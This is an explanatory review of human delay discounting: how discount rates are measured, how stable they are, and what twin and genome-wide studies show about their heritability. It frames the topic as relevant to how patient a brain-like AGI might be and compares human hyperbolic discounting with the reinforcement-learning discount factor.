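# How and why people differ in delay discounting, and what this implies for the patience of a brain-like AGI

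## What a discount rate is and how it is measured

Delay discounting is the fall in a reward's subjective value as the delay before receiving it grows. Offered $55 today or $75 in 61 days, some people take the $55 and others wait. Those who take the $55 discount more steeply, because the delayed $75 is worth less to them than $55 now. These differences matter because steep discounting goes along with drug use, problem gambling, and poor financial and health choices (Wan, Myerson and colleagues, 2026, *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*). A brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that runs learning and motivation algorithms like the brain's, would also need some setting for how heavily the future counts, and human variation gives an idea of how widely that setting can vary.

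*Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (Wang and Monterosso, 2025) traces the method for measuring discount rates to experiments in which a rat or pigeon learns that one lever brings one food pellet immediately and another brings two pellets after, say, three seconds. The experimenter varies the amounts and delays to find out how much value a reward loses with each extra second. Studies of people mostly use the same logic, with money instead of pellets and months instead of seconds.

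### The discounting curve

Most psychologists describe the fall in value with a formula that the psychologist James Mazur proposed in 1987:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the amount of the delayed reward, D the delay (usually in days), V what the reward is worth now, and k the discount rate. The larger k is, the faster value falls with delay. When D equals 1/k, the denominator is 2, so 1/k is the delay at which a reward loses half its value. At k = 0.01 per day, $100 is worth $50 at a delay of 100 days, $33 at 200 days and $20 at 400 days.

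The formula can also be used to infer k from a person's choices, as every questionnaire on discounting does. If someone finds $55 now and $75 in 61 days equally good, then 55 = 75/(1 + 61k), so k is about 0.006. Anyone who takes the $55 has a higher k than that, and anyone who waits has a lower one.

Economists have traditionally preferred an exponential curve, V = Ae^(−kD), in which a reward loses the same fraction of its remaining value each day. (This k is a different quantity from Mazur's, and the half-value delay is about 0.69/k.) The hyperbola drops quickly at first and then flattens. If $100 falls to $50 at 100 days on both curves, then at 400 days it is worth about $6 on the exponential and $20 on the hyperbola, and at 1,000 days it is worth about 10 cents on the exponential and $9 on the hyperbola.

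Because of that flattening, a person's preference can reverse when both options are delayed by the same amount. Someone with a hyperbolic k of 0.01 values $75 in 61 days at about $47, and so takes $55 today instead. If both options are pushed back by a year, the values become roughly $12 for the smaller sum and $14 for the larger, and the same person prefers to wait. An exponential discounter never reverses, because the extra year shrinks both values by the same proportion. Wang and Monterosso point out that hyperbolic discounting therefore conflicts with standard economic models of a rational agent, but it matches people's choices somewhat better. Garofalo, Degni and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evidence on Delay Discounting*, fitted both curves to the choices of 357 healthy Italians. For the median person, the hyperbola accounted for 75% of the variation in the answers and the exponential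 for 64%. Theories of discounting differ on why value should fall along a hyperbola.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, normally discounts rewards exponentially, in small steps. A reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its value, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its value in about 69 steps. With γ = 0.999, it takes about 693, so raising γ by less than 1% makes this delay ten times as long. How much patience a given γ produces also depends on how long a step lasts, since 69 steps take about a minute if each lasts a second, or about ten weeks if each lasts a day. No single γ reproduces a human hyperbola at every delay, and one that matches it at 100 days gives far too low a value at 1,000 days.

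### The questionnaire and the adjusting task

The commonest paper test is the Monetary Choice Questionnaire. Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, used 27 choices between an immediate sum of $11 to $80 and a larger sum of $25 to $85 after a delay of between one week and six months. Each choice has its own break-even k, which follows from the amounts and the delay. There are nine levels of k, each about two and a half times the one before, and three choices at each level, with a small, a medium and a large delayed sum. beezdiscounting's *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, the guide to a piece of scoring software, gives the levels as running from 0.00016 to 0.25 per day. Some of the choices, with the half-value delays that follow from them, are these:

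| Choice | Break-even k (per day) | Half-value delay (1/k) |
|---|---|---|
| $54 today or $55 in 117 days | 0.00016 | about 17 years |
| $47 today or $50 in 160 days | 0.0004 | about 7 years |
| $55 today or $75 in 61 days | 0.006 | about 5½ months |
| $14 today or $25 in 19 days | 0.041 | about 24 days |
| $25 today or $60 in 14 days | 0.1 | 10 days |
| $31 today or $85 in 7 days | 0.25 | 4 days |

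To score the answers, a researcher puts the choices in order of k and finds where the person switches. Someone who takes the immediate money at every level up to 0.006 and waits at every level from 0.016 upwards has a k between those two, usually estimated as their geometric mean, about 0.01. Many people do not switch cleanly, so the researcher gives them the k that agrees with the largest number of their answers. Yeh, Tegge and colleagues (2023), in *Discounting of delayed rewards*, count five possible scores from one completed sheet: one from all 27 answers, one for each of the three reward sizes, and the geometric mean of those three.

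A person who always waits receives the lowest k on the list, and one who never waits receives the highest, according to CamCOPS's *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)*, the manual page of a clinical testing program. A score of 0.25 therefore means "0.25 or more", which limits the questionnaire's usefulness for very impatient groups. *Temporal distortion may mediate the association between problematic mobile gaming and delay discounting* (2025) describes a 36-item version that adds nine choices with k as high as 4.0, a half-value delay of six hours. At the patient end, the 17-year figure is an extrapolation, because the longest delay on the questionnaire is 186 days. The most patient score shows only that a person is willing to wait four months for one extra dollar.

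The adjusting-amount task takes longer and depends less on the formula. Wan and colleagues gave it to 596 American adults. In one part, participants first chose between $1,250 now and $2,500 in a year. If they preferred to wait, the immediate offer rose to $1,875. If they then took the $1,875, the next offer fell to $1,563. Each change was half the size of the last, and six choices were enough to estimate, to within about $20, the sum now that felt equal to $2,500 in a year. If that sum was $1,500, the delayed reward kept 60% of its value over 365 days, which on Mazur's formula makes k about 0.0018 and the half-value delay about a year and a half. Participants repeated the procedure for three amounts, each at delays of one month, three months, one year, three years and ten years, making 90 choices in all.

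### Why researchers log k, and when they use an area instead

Most people have a small discount rate k, but a few have one that is tens or hundreds of times larger, so a plain average mostly reflects those few. Taking the logarithm of k turns equal ratios into equal steps, so going from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as going from 0.01 to 0.1. The results then form something close to a bell curve. Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, found this pattern among their students, and Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci*, logged the scores of 134,935 people for the same reason. Since 1/k is the half-value delay, each step down in log k multiplies that delay by a fixed amount.

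Discount rates vary widely even among healthy people. Garofalo and colleagues report percentiles of log k by sex and education. Among men with 9 to 13 years of schooling, the tenth percentile is −6.16 and the ninetieth is −1.42. If these are natural logarithms, as seems likely from the men's other scores, the half-value delay is about 470 days at the tenth percentile, about two months at the median, and about 4 days at the ninetieth.

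Some people's answers do not follow a hyperbola, and for them k can mislead. Researchers can instead use the area under the curve. They plot the reward's value, as a fraction of its full amount, against the delay, as a fraction of the longest delay in the task. They then join the points with straight lines and add up the areas of the trapezoids beneath them. Each trapezoid's area is the gap between two neighboring delays multiplied by the average of the two values. The total lies between 0 and 1, and a larger area means more patience. Wan and colleagues chose this measure because it doesn't require a particular formula for discounting.

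A drawback is that the area depends on the task's longest delay. A person with a k of exactly 0.01 would score about 0.4 on Garofalo and colleagues' task, which stops at a year, and about 0.1 on Wan and colleagues' task, which runs to ten years. On the longer task, the years from three to ten take up 70% of the graph's width. Areas from different tasks are therefore hard to compare, while values of k at least share a unit.

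### Correlation, standardised mean difference and heritability

Three statistics carry most of the evidence on differences between people.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across the same people. It is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear trend, and −1 if they lie on a falling straight line. It doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so if everyone's k doubled between January and June, the correlation between the two months would still be 1.

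A standardised mean difference, written d or g, is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. Garofalo and colleagues compared their healthy volunteers with ten patients who had damage to the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps to assign value to rewards. The patients' average log k was −2.33 and the volunteers' −3.79, with a spread among the volunteers of 2.27. The difference is about 0.65. A gap of that size puts the average patient above roughly three quarters of the volunteers, and still leaves a great many volunteers who discount more steeply than a great many patients. (With ten patients the figure is also very rough.)

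Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait, within a given population, that is associated with genetic differences. Thorpe and colleagues cite twin-study estimates of 35 to 62% for delay discounting. These figures describe differences between people, so they can't be used to work out how much of one person's impatience comes from genes. A trait can be heritable and still change. Heritability can also change. If everyone in a country came to have similar income and schooling, those factors would account for less of the variation in discounting, and heritability would rise without any change in anyone's genes.

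### One person, several discount rates

A person's k varies with the size of the reward. People discount larger sums less steeply than smaller ones, which researchers call the amount effect or magnitude effect. Wan and colleagues found it in all four of their age groups, with a larger area under the curve for $2,500 than for $150, and a larger one still for $30,000. The questionnaire covers a much narrower range of sums, but when Wan, Green and Myerson (2025), in *Brief Assessments of Delay Discounting*, kept only its small and large items, they still found a clear effect for gains, though a far smaller one for delayed losses. In the same data, people's scores for the two amounts correlated above 0.69. So the same person has a different k for $30 and for $80, but someone who is impatient about one is usually impatient about the other.

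A more serious doubt is whether choices about imaginary money reflect anything beyond the task itself. One part of this doubt, that people might choose differently if the money were real, can be set aside. Kirby and colleagues gave each participant a one-in-six chance of receiving one of the rewards they had chosen, but most later studies use only hypothetical rewards. Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal discounting when outcomes are experienced in the moment*, reviewed comparisons of the two methods and found little sign that real payment consistently changes people's choices. *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors* (2022) likewise relies on earlier findings that people discount real and hypothetical rewards at similar rates.

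Someone who chooses $75 in 61 days can do other things in the meantime, whereas the rat has to stand and wait. When researchers make people wait through the delays, their choices often don't correlate with their questionnaire answers. In *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* (2026), George, Moll and colleagues had 226 people choose either 2 to 8 points after one second or 12 points after 2 to 16 seconds. These choices had a correlation of −0.05 with the same people's answers to a 12-item survey about hypothetical rewards, and the data ruled out a correlation stronger than 0.20 in either direction. Patt and colleagues offered 44 students a partly hidden photograph at once or the whole picture after up to 25 seconds, and found no correlation with hypothetical choices about money. *Experience Matters* (2019) also reports no correlation between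 choices with experienced delays and the 27-item questionnaire, and suggests that people may not foresee how unpleasant a 30-second wait can be.

These tasks have their own problems. In George and colleagues' experiment, the earning period lasted 20 minutes, so waiting took up time that participants could have used to earn more points. They may have chosen the quick option because it earned more overall, not because they were impatient. George and colleagues answer that their participants differed widely even though they understood the task, but people can also differ in how well they work out the best rate of earning. Patt and colleagues changed both the kind of reward and the kind of delay, so it is hard to know which change broke the link.

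Lukinova and colleagues kept more constant between tasks and got a different answer. Their 63 students in Shanghai earned coins, later exchanged for real money, in three versions of one task. In the first, sounds signalled the amount and the delay, and the students watched a clock for the seconds they had chosen to wait. The second used written offers instead of sounds, and the third used written offers with delays in days. The two tasks with short waits correlated at 0.79, the two written tasks at 0.61, and the sound task with the task in days at 0.40. The shared screen layout explained some of this agreement. When another 25 students did the written tasks in a plainer format, the two tasks with short waits correlated at only 0.42. Still, a modest link between willingness to wait seconds and willingness to wait days seems more likely than no link, at least when the reward is the same.

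The level of k differed greatly between the two tasks. A reward that lost half its value over 10 seconds in the short task took roughly 10 days to do so in the long one. After adjusting for the different sums at stake, Lukinova and colleagues estimated that discount rates differed about 10,000-fold. In a further experiment, people treated seven days and one week as nearly the same delay, which is evidence against the explanation that the students read the numbers and ignored the units. The remaining explanations are that people judge a delay relative to the others on offer, and that sitting through a wait is unpleasant in a way that postponing a payment is not. Either way, a k of 0.01 per day from a questionnaire can't be used to predict how many seconds the same person would sit and wait for a reward.

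## Repeated measurement: how stable a person's discount rate is

Researchers who give the same people a discounting test twice can check whether people keep their rank order, so that those who were more patient than most the first time still are the second time. This is measured by test-retest reliability, the correlation between the two sets of scores. Researchers can also check whether the group's average has changed, which a correlation can't detect. Either can change without the other. For example, teenagers may all grow more patient but keep their order, while some adults may become more patient and others less, leaving the adult average unchanged.

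### What the retests found

Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability*, pooled 30 publications with 39 separate samples and 262 measures of discounting. The retest correlation was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.72). Average discounting hardly changed between tests. The average shift, divided by the spread of individual changes, was 0.048 (interval −0.051 to 0.146). If log k varied as widely as it did among Garofalo and colleagues' Italian volunteers, a shift of that size would change k by about 9%.

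The pooled figure also covers probability discounting, the fall in a reward's value as it becomes less certain. Gelino and colleagues found that tests with delays gave more repeatable scores, so the figure for delay discounting alone is probably a little higher. Scores were also more repeatable when the participants were adults, the reward was money, or the second test came within a month.

A longer gap between measurements lowers the correlation less than one might expect. Kirby's 2009 study, a common reference point for adults, found a correlation of 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year, according to *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments*. In *Temporal reliability and stability of delay discounting*, Strickland, Gelino and colleagues (2023) gave the 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire to 680 people recruited online, roughly every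 three months for two years. Correlations between pairs of sessions ranged from 0.78 to 0.86, with a mean of 0.83, and the average discount rate barely shifted. These correlations may somewhat overstate the questionnaire's reliability, since the items never change and people who keep filling in surveys for two years may be unusually consistent.

If discount rates drifted steadily, the correlation would fall much further over two years than over three months. Much of the shortfall from 1 seems to be present even when people retake the test immediately, which suggests noise in the test. In *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control* (Arfer and Luhmann, 2017), 181 users of Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, took six short discounting tests twice in one sitting. The correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. For the 93 people in the one-month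 comparison, they ranged from 0.72 to 0.82.

Some studies found lower stability. *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* reports a correlation of 0.51 for the Monetary Choice Questionnaire in 97 people tested twice, about six months apart. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* reports correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 across three sessions.

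The lowest figures come from an economic field study, *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (Meier and Sprenger, 2015), at a Boston center that prepares tax returns free for people on low incomes. In 2007 and 2008, Meier and Sprenger offered visitors 22 choices between $50 and a smaller, earlier sum, and paid one visitor in ten according to one of their choices. The group's estimated discount factor was 0.954 per month in both years. But the 203 people who gave consistent answers in each year made the same choice both times in only 73% of cases, where chance would give about half. Their choices in the two years correlated at 0.46, and the monthly discount factors calculated from those choices at only 0.25. This last correlation is probably low partly because Meier and Sprenger used just three switching points per person to estimate both the discount factor and a separate penalty for any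 reward that isn't immediate, so one careless answer could change both estimates.

Adolescents show the reverse pattern, in which the average discount rate changes but people's rank order stays fairly steady. Anokhin and colleagues (2015), in *Long-term test-retest reliability of delayed reward discounting in adolescents*, tested 126 people aged 16 and 111 aged 18, then retested them two years later. The correlations between the two tests were 0.67 for the younger group and 0.76 for the older one, while the average discount rate fell modestly. *Reliability in adolescent fMRI within two years* followed a younger group from 14 to 16 and found a reliability of 0.47, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.61, and the average discount rate fell again. If the logged discount rates use natural logs, the typical half-value delay rose from about 113 days to 138.

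In order of starting age, the figures for these groups are 0.47, 0.67 and 0.76, which may mean that how people rank relative to one another becomes more stable during their teens. That would fit the better reliability Gelino and colleagues found in adults. But the studies differed in more than age, and the gap between Anokhin and colleagues' two groups is small enough to be due to chance.

### What a reliability of 0.7 means for one person

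Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.7 and someone scores as more patient than 84% of people, one standard deviation above the average. The best forecast for that person's second score is 0.7 standard deviations above the average, or more patient than 76% of people, because extreme scores are usually partly due to luck. The forecast is very imprecise. The second score has a 95% chance of falling between the 24th and 98th percentiles, and about a one in six chance of being in the less patient half.

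If scores varied as much as they did among Garofalo and colleagues' volunteers, the first score would correspond to a half-value delay of about 14 months. The forecast for the second would be about 7 months, and two thirds of people with that first score would have a second score between six weeks and three years.

A clinician therefore can't conclude much from one person's score, or from a change in it between visits. Group averages are much more reliable because individual errors largely cancel. In a group of 100, the random error in the average is a tenth as large as in a single score.

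### How noise shrinks other findings

Random error also weakens the apparent link between discounting and anything else. Bartels, Li and Bharti (2023), in *How Well Do Laboratory-Derived Estimates of Time Preference Predict Real-World Behaviors?*, correct for this with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Rearranged, it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

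A 12-item discounting test had a retest correlation of 0.70 over four and a half months in 1,308 people. If a measure of saving were equally noisy, a true correlation of 0.30 between saving and discounting would appear as 0.21, and even a perfect one as 0.70.

Noise also shrinks the standardised mean difference between groups, because it widens the spread within each group without changing the averages. In a twin study, noise makes even identical twins look different, which lowers the heritability estimate. The table assumes that only the discounting score is noisy.

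| Reliability of the discounting score | A true correlation of 0.30 appears as | A true group difference of 0.80 appears as | A true heritability of 60% appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 30% |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 42% |
| 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 50% |

At a reliability of 0.7, a study also needs about 40% more participants to detect the same underlying correlation.

Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true figure, but if they use a retest correlation over a year, they count real change as noise, and the correction can be too large. The formula also covers only random error. If one group answers more carelessly than another, the groups can appear to differ in discounting when they don't.

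### Trait or state

Arfer and Luhmann observe that researchers have seldom treated discounting as a personality trait, although it seems to qualify as one. Its retest correlations are about as high as those of personality tests. Different tests of patience about money also agree fairly well. Bartels and colleagues gave participants a second test with smaller sums and shorter delays, and its measure of long-run patience correlated at 0.76 with their own 12-item score. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* reports that choices about food are repeatable too, at least over a few weeks.

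Some evidence also suggests that discounting precedes the behavior associated with it. *Multiple behavioural impulsivity tasks predict prospective alcohol involvement in adolescents* reports that teenagers' discounting predicted their involvement with alcohol six months later, while their involvement with alcohol never predicted later discounting. This fits with discounting being a lasting disposition, though something else could still cause both.

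The argument against calling discounting a trait is that the same person discounts differently depending on the amount, the kind of reward and the setting. Arfer and Luhmann cite a study in which pathological gamblers were less patient in an off-track betting parlor than in neutral surroundings. Illness may also affect discounting. *Computational Perspectives on Cognition in Anorexia Nervosa* describes patients who discounted less steeply than healthy people while underweight but normally after regaining weight, which suggests a temporary state rather than a trait. Other studies of anorexia found no difference from healthy people at either stage.

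Much of this is compatible with discounting being a trait. To call it a trait is to make a claim about how people rank in patience, and if a betting parlor makes every gambler less patient by a similar amount, their ranking stays the same. The amount effect works this way, since people who are impatient about small sums are usually impatient about large ones too. The framing effects that Wang and Monterosso review, and other experimental shifts in discounting, count against a trait only if they also change the ranking.

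Arfer and Luhmann cite studies in which patience about health, sex or interesting work had no strong relation to patience about money. Noise explains part of this, since two tests with reliabilities of 0.7 will correlate at only about 0.7 even if they measure the same thing. But that much noise wouldn't make a strong relation look weak. Patience about money, as these tests measure it, looks like a fairly stable trait, but it is much less clear that people have a single level of patience that applies to all kinds of reward.

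### Whether the scores predict real decisions

A test can give repeatable scores and still be of little use for predicting anything else. Arfer and Luhmann asked their 181 participants about ten everyday matters, including tobacco, exercise, saving and flossing. They fitted a statistical model to nine tenths of the participants, used it to predict the answers of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone. This method, called cross-validation, keeps chance patterns in the data used to fit a model from inflating its measured accuracy.

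The discounting scores were almost no help. Guessing the more common answer about tobacco for everyone was right 76% of the time, and guesses that used the scores were right 75% or 76% of the time. Arfer and Luhmann then turned to 7,127 Americans aged 41 to 50 in a national survey, who had stated how much extra money they would need to wait a month, or a year, for a $1,000 prize. Many of the 40 outcomes had statistically significant links with these answers, but the answers improved guesses most for having a retirement account, and only from 52% right to 57%.

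This is weaker evidence against these measures than the paper's title suggests. About 95% of the people in the survey said that no court had ever convicted them of a crime. Even if a score identified people with twice the usual chance of a conviction, "no conviction" would still be the best guess for each of them, so the score would not increase the share of correct guesses. For outcomes on a scale, such as income, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the typical forecast error by only about 5%. A modest correlation will therefore usually look almost useless for predicting what individuals do. Arfer and Luhmann say that their results don't contradict the earlier findings of an association.

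Those associations are modest. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008), in *Individual laboratory-measured discount rates predict field behavior*, measured 555 people's discount rates and found no correlation above 0.28 with any single behavior, such as smoking or exercise, and many correlations near zero. Yet the discount rate predicted these behaviors at least as well as any other variable in their data, including age, sex and education.

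Bartels and colleagues asked their 1,308 participants about 36 behaviors, from saving for retirement to flossing. Discounting correlated with about half of them, and the correlations remained after adjusting for 15 other variables, including demographics and personality scales. Discounting ranked in the middle of the 16 variables as a predictor. Bartels and colleagues also asked 55 researchers who study time preference to forecast the correlations. Their forecasts averaged only 0.11 but still tended to be too high.

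Noise in the tests accounts for only part of this weakness. Chabris and colleagues' highest correlation, 0.28, would rise to about 0.33 after correction for a discounting test with a reliability of 0.7, and to 0.40 if the measure of behavior were just as noisy. The same correction would barely change a correlation near zero. Combining behaviors helps somewhat, because each one has many causes of its own. When Chabris and colleagues combined them, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.38. Bartels and colleagues doubt that such combinations are always justified, since behaviors within one domain, such as health, differed widely in how they related to discounting. Arfer and Luhmann suggest matching the test to the behavior, for instance by offering people cookies in a kitchen to predict obesity. That seems worth trying if patience differs between kinds of reward.

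### Stable people or stable circumstances

A person's score can stay stable because their circumstances do, even if nothing lasting in their character produces it. Bartels and colleagues point out that choices between money now and money later also depend on how much someone has and needs, whether they trust the later payment to arrive, and how much inflation they expect. Someone who is behind on the rent in January may well be behind in May, and has good reason to take the earlier payment both times. A group of equally patient people who differ only in their finances could therefore still produce a high retest correlation.

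A change in circumstances that affects everyone could also fail to show up in that correlation. Meier and Sprenger cite work by Krupka and Stephens, who found that discount rates in hypothetical choices rose while inflation was climbing in the 1970s.

Meier and Sprenger had their participants' tax records, so they could partly test whether circumstances explain people's discount rates. Changes in income, unemployment, family composition and tax refunds didn't predict whose answers would change. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that the scores simply follow people's finances from year to year. The correlations between the two years were so low that much of the change in scores was probably noise, and with only 203 people, that noise could easily hide a moderate effect of losing a job. A one-year comparison also can't show the effect of circumstances that last for decades, such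 as having grown up poor.

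## Twin and genome studies: how much of the difference is genetic

Twins who grow up together share their parents' income, neighborhood and habits. Researchers can use such twins to estimate how much of the variation in patience comes from the family home and how much is associated with genes, which they can't do by retesting unrelated people.

### How the twin method works

Identical twins have practically the same DNA, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genetic variants on which people differ. Researchers give a discounting test to many pairs of each kind and calculate how closely the twins' scores correlate. If the correlation is higher for identical twins, the usual explanation is that they share more genes.

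The standard model, which Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023), in *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*, describe, splits the differences between people into three parts. A is the part due to genes whose effects simply add up, C is the part due to the environment that twins share, and E is everything else, including experiences that only one twin had and errors in the test. The three add up to 1. Identical twins share all of A and C, so their correlation should equal A + C. Fraternal twins share only half of A, so theirs should equal ½A + C. The difference between the two correlations is ½A, and doubling it gives the heritability:

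heritability = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

If identical twins correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.30, heritability is 40%, the shared environment accounts for 10%, and the remaining 50% comes from the nonshared environment and measurement error.

The calculation depends on the equal environments assumption, that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect patience. If parents treat identical twins more alike and this makes the twins more similar in patience, the formula counts that similarity as genetic. The model also assumes that parents didn't choose each other for being similarly patient. If they did, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants, and the heritability estimate is too low.

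### What the twin studies found

Anokhin, Golosheykin and colleagues (2011), in *Heritability of delay discounting in adolescence*, offered twins a real choice between $7 immediately and $10 in seven days. Heritability was 30% at age 12 and 51% at age 14, and the same genetic factors seemed to influence the choice at both ages. Rabinowitz, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults*, cite heritability estimates of 35 to 66% for late adolescence.

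Heritability estimates could rise with age even if genes don't matter more as children grow up, because older teenagers seem to give more repeatable answers. If reliability rose from 0.47 to 0.76, the range across the adolescent retests, the drop in noise alone would raise a heritability estimate of 30% to about 49%.

A smaller study, *Delay discounting in adolescence depends on whom you wait for* (van Rijn, van de Groep and colleagues, 2024), found a conflicting result. It had 55 identical and 41 fraternal twin pairs, aged 14 to 17, choose between €2 to €8 now and €10 after 2 to 90 days. When the delayed money was for themselves, the identical twins correlated at 0.27 and the fraternal twins at 0.60. The fitted model attributed none of the variation to genes and 39% to shared environment.

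Falconer's formula, given above, would produce an impossible heritability of −66% here. No common theory predicts that fraternal twins are more alike than identical ones, so chance probably produced much of this result. With 55 pairs, a correlation of 0.27 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.50. Van Rijn and colleagues warn that their sample may be too small for this kind of model.

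Hübler (2018), in *Heritability of Time Preference*, used a much larger sample of German twins but a cruder measure, the twins' ratings of their own patience from 0 to 10. The working-paper version (Hübler 2017) reports data from 703 identical and 775 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 25. The identical twins' ratings correlated at 0.24 and the fraternal twins' at almost zero. If the effects of genes simply added up, the fraternal twins' ratings should have correlated at about 0.12, half the identical twins' correlation. Hübler therefore attributes most of the genetic share, which is 23% in total, to dominance, in which the effect of one copy of a gene depends on the other copy. Hübler also cites a Swedish twin study in which genetic differences accounted for about a third of the variation in how much people saved.

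Kettlewell and colleagues pooled the earlier twin studies of discounting and estimated a heritability of 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 59%. But they got a different result from their own experiment, which used adult Australian twins and real money. Their preferred analysis, which adjusted for people's attitudes to risk, attributed none of the variation to genes and 33% to the environment that siblings share. When they repeated the analysis without that adjustment, it attributed that share to genes instead.

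The adjustment matters because $75 may not feel 36% better than $55. If someone finds $55 now and $75 in 61 days equally good, k is about 0.006 if value rises in proportion to the sum. If value rises with the square root of the sum, the $75 is worth only 17% more, and k is about 0.003. Economists estimate this curvature from choices between gambles, and Kettlewell and colleagues found that risk aversion was 36 to 48% heritable. They suggest that earlier twin studies may have partly measured the heritability of risk aversion. That is plausible, but their results changed a good deal with the choice of model, so their estimate of zero heritability for discounting isn't very secure either. Judging by the twin studies, genes probably explain some of the variation in answers to discounting tests, perhaps about a third, but it's uncertain how much of that influence is on patience itself.

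### How a genome-wide association study works

The twin method infers genetic influence from family resemblance and doesn't identify any genes. In a genome-wide association study, researchers look for specific genetic variants. People commonly differ by a single DNA letter at millions of places in the genome, each called a single-nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP. At most of these places, a person carries zero, one or two copies of the less common letter. Researchers read a large number of SNPs from saliva, infer many more from those, and test each one separately to see whether people with more copies have a higher or lower log k.

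Thorpe and colleagues ran this test on about 14 million variants. Their 134,935 participants were customers of the genetic-testing company 23andMe who had filled in the 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire. Each test adjusted for age, sex and five measures of ancestry, because a variant that is merely more common in one ancestral group could otherwise seem to affect discounting.

At the usual significance level of 1 in 20, 14 million tests would produce about 700,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 20 million. Parents tend to pass on neighboring variants together, so a significant result points to a stretch of the genome, called a locus, rather than a particular gene.

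Researchers can also estimate the SNP heritability, the combined effect of all the common variants, including those too weak to pass the threshold. Thorpe and colleagues used linkage disequilibrium score regression. When people inherit a variant along with many neighbors, its measured association also reflects the neighbors' effects. If thousands of small effects are scattered across the genome, variants with many such neighbors should therefore show stronger associations on average. The method estimates the SNP heritability from how much stronger they are.

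### What the genome studies of adults found

The first large study was Sanchez-Roige, Fontanillas and colleagues (2018), *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting in 23,217 adult research participants*. It estimated SNP heritability at 12% and found one variant that reached genome-wide significance (p = 2.4 × 10⁻⁸), in the gene GPM6B on the X chromosome.

With almost six times as many people, Thorpe and colleagues estimated SNP heritability at 9.85%, with a standard error of 0.57 percentage points, and found 11 loci. The GPM6B variant was not among them, as its p-value was now 0.053. Its apparent share of the variation in discounting, calculated from the p-values and sample sizes, fell from about 0.13% to 0.003%. The larger sample included people from the 2018 study, so the new participants on their own probably showed no effect. Thorpe and colleagues think the original finding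 may have been a false positive, a risk that would have been higher because the variant is rare. They also note that mice without the gene behave differently on tests related to impulsivity, so the gene might still matter even if this variant doesn't.

The 11 new loci have tiny effects. The strongest association had a p-value of 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, which in a sample this large means the variant accounts for about 0.045% of the variation. All 11 lead variants together account for less than 0.5%. The rest of the 9.85% must come from a very large number of variants with even smaller effects.

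The loci aren't specific to patience either. Earlier studies had linked 10 of the 11 to other traits. The strongest, on chromosome 6, had already turned up in studies of risk-taking, smoking, bipolar disorder, intelligence, schooling, household income and body mass index.

### The overlap with education and intelligence

A genetic correlation measures how far the variants associated with one trait are also associated with another. Researchers can estimate it from two separate groups of people, so nobody has to be measured on both traits. Thorpe and colleagues compared discounting with 109 other traits and found a significant genetic correlation for 73. One of the strongest was with educational attainment, at −0.57, so variants associated with steeper discounting tend to be associated with less schooling.

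Some of this overlap could arise because people who discount steeply leave school earlier, and some because schooling makes people more patient. The same variants might also affect both traits through some other ability. Thorpe and colleagues used a method called GWAS-by-subtraction to remove this overlap. They took the results of large genome studies of educational attainment, intelligence and executive function (the ability to control one's attention and actions). For each variant, a statistical model estimated the association with discounting expected from its associations with those three traits, and subtracted it from the observed association. The remainders describe genetic differences in discounting that are unrelated to the three traits.

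| Trait | Genetic correlation with discounting | After subtracting the cognitive traits |
|---|---|---|
| Educational attainment | −0.57 | removed by the method |
| Intelligence | −0.39 | removed by the method |
| Executive function | −0.16 | removed by the method |
| Non-planning impulsivity (questionnaire) | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| ADHD | 0.33 | no longer significant |
| Smoking initiation | 0.32 | 0.12 |
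| Body mass index | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Major depression | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.16 | −0.14 |

Thorpe and colleagues rechecked 70 correlations, of which 19 remained significant. No single variant still passed the genome-wide threshold, although 7 of the 11 original loci had p-values below 5 × 10⁻⁵. Subtracting education made the most difference.

The genetic influences on discounting therefore aren't just those on intelligence and schooling. But the subtraction probably removes too much. If patience helps people stay in school, some variants are associated with schooling because they affect patience, and the method discards their effects too. The remaining estimates are also noisier than the original ones, so some of the 51 lost correlations may still exist but be too weak to detect. The drop for smoking, from 0.32 to 0.12, is probably too large to be noise.

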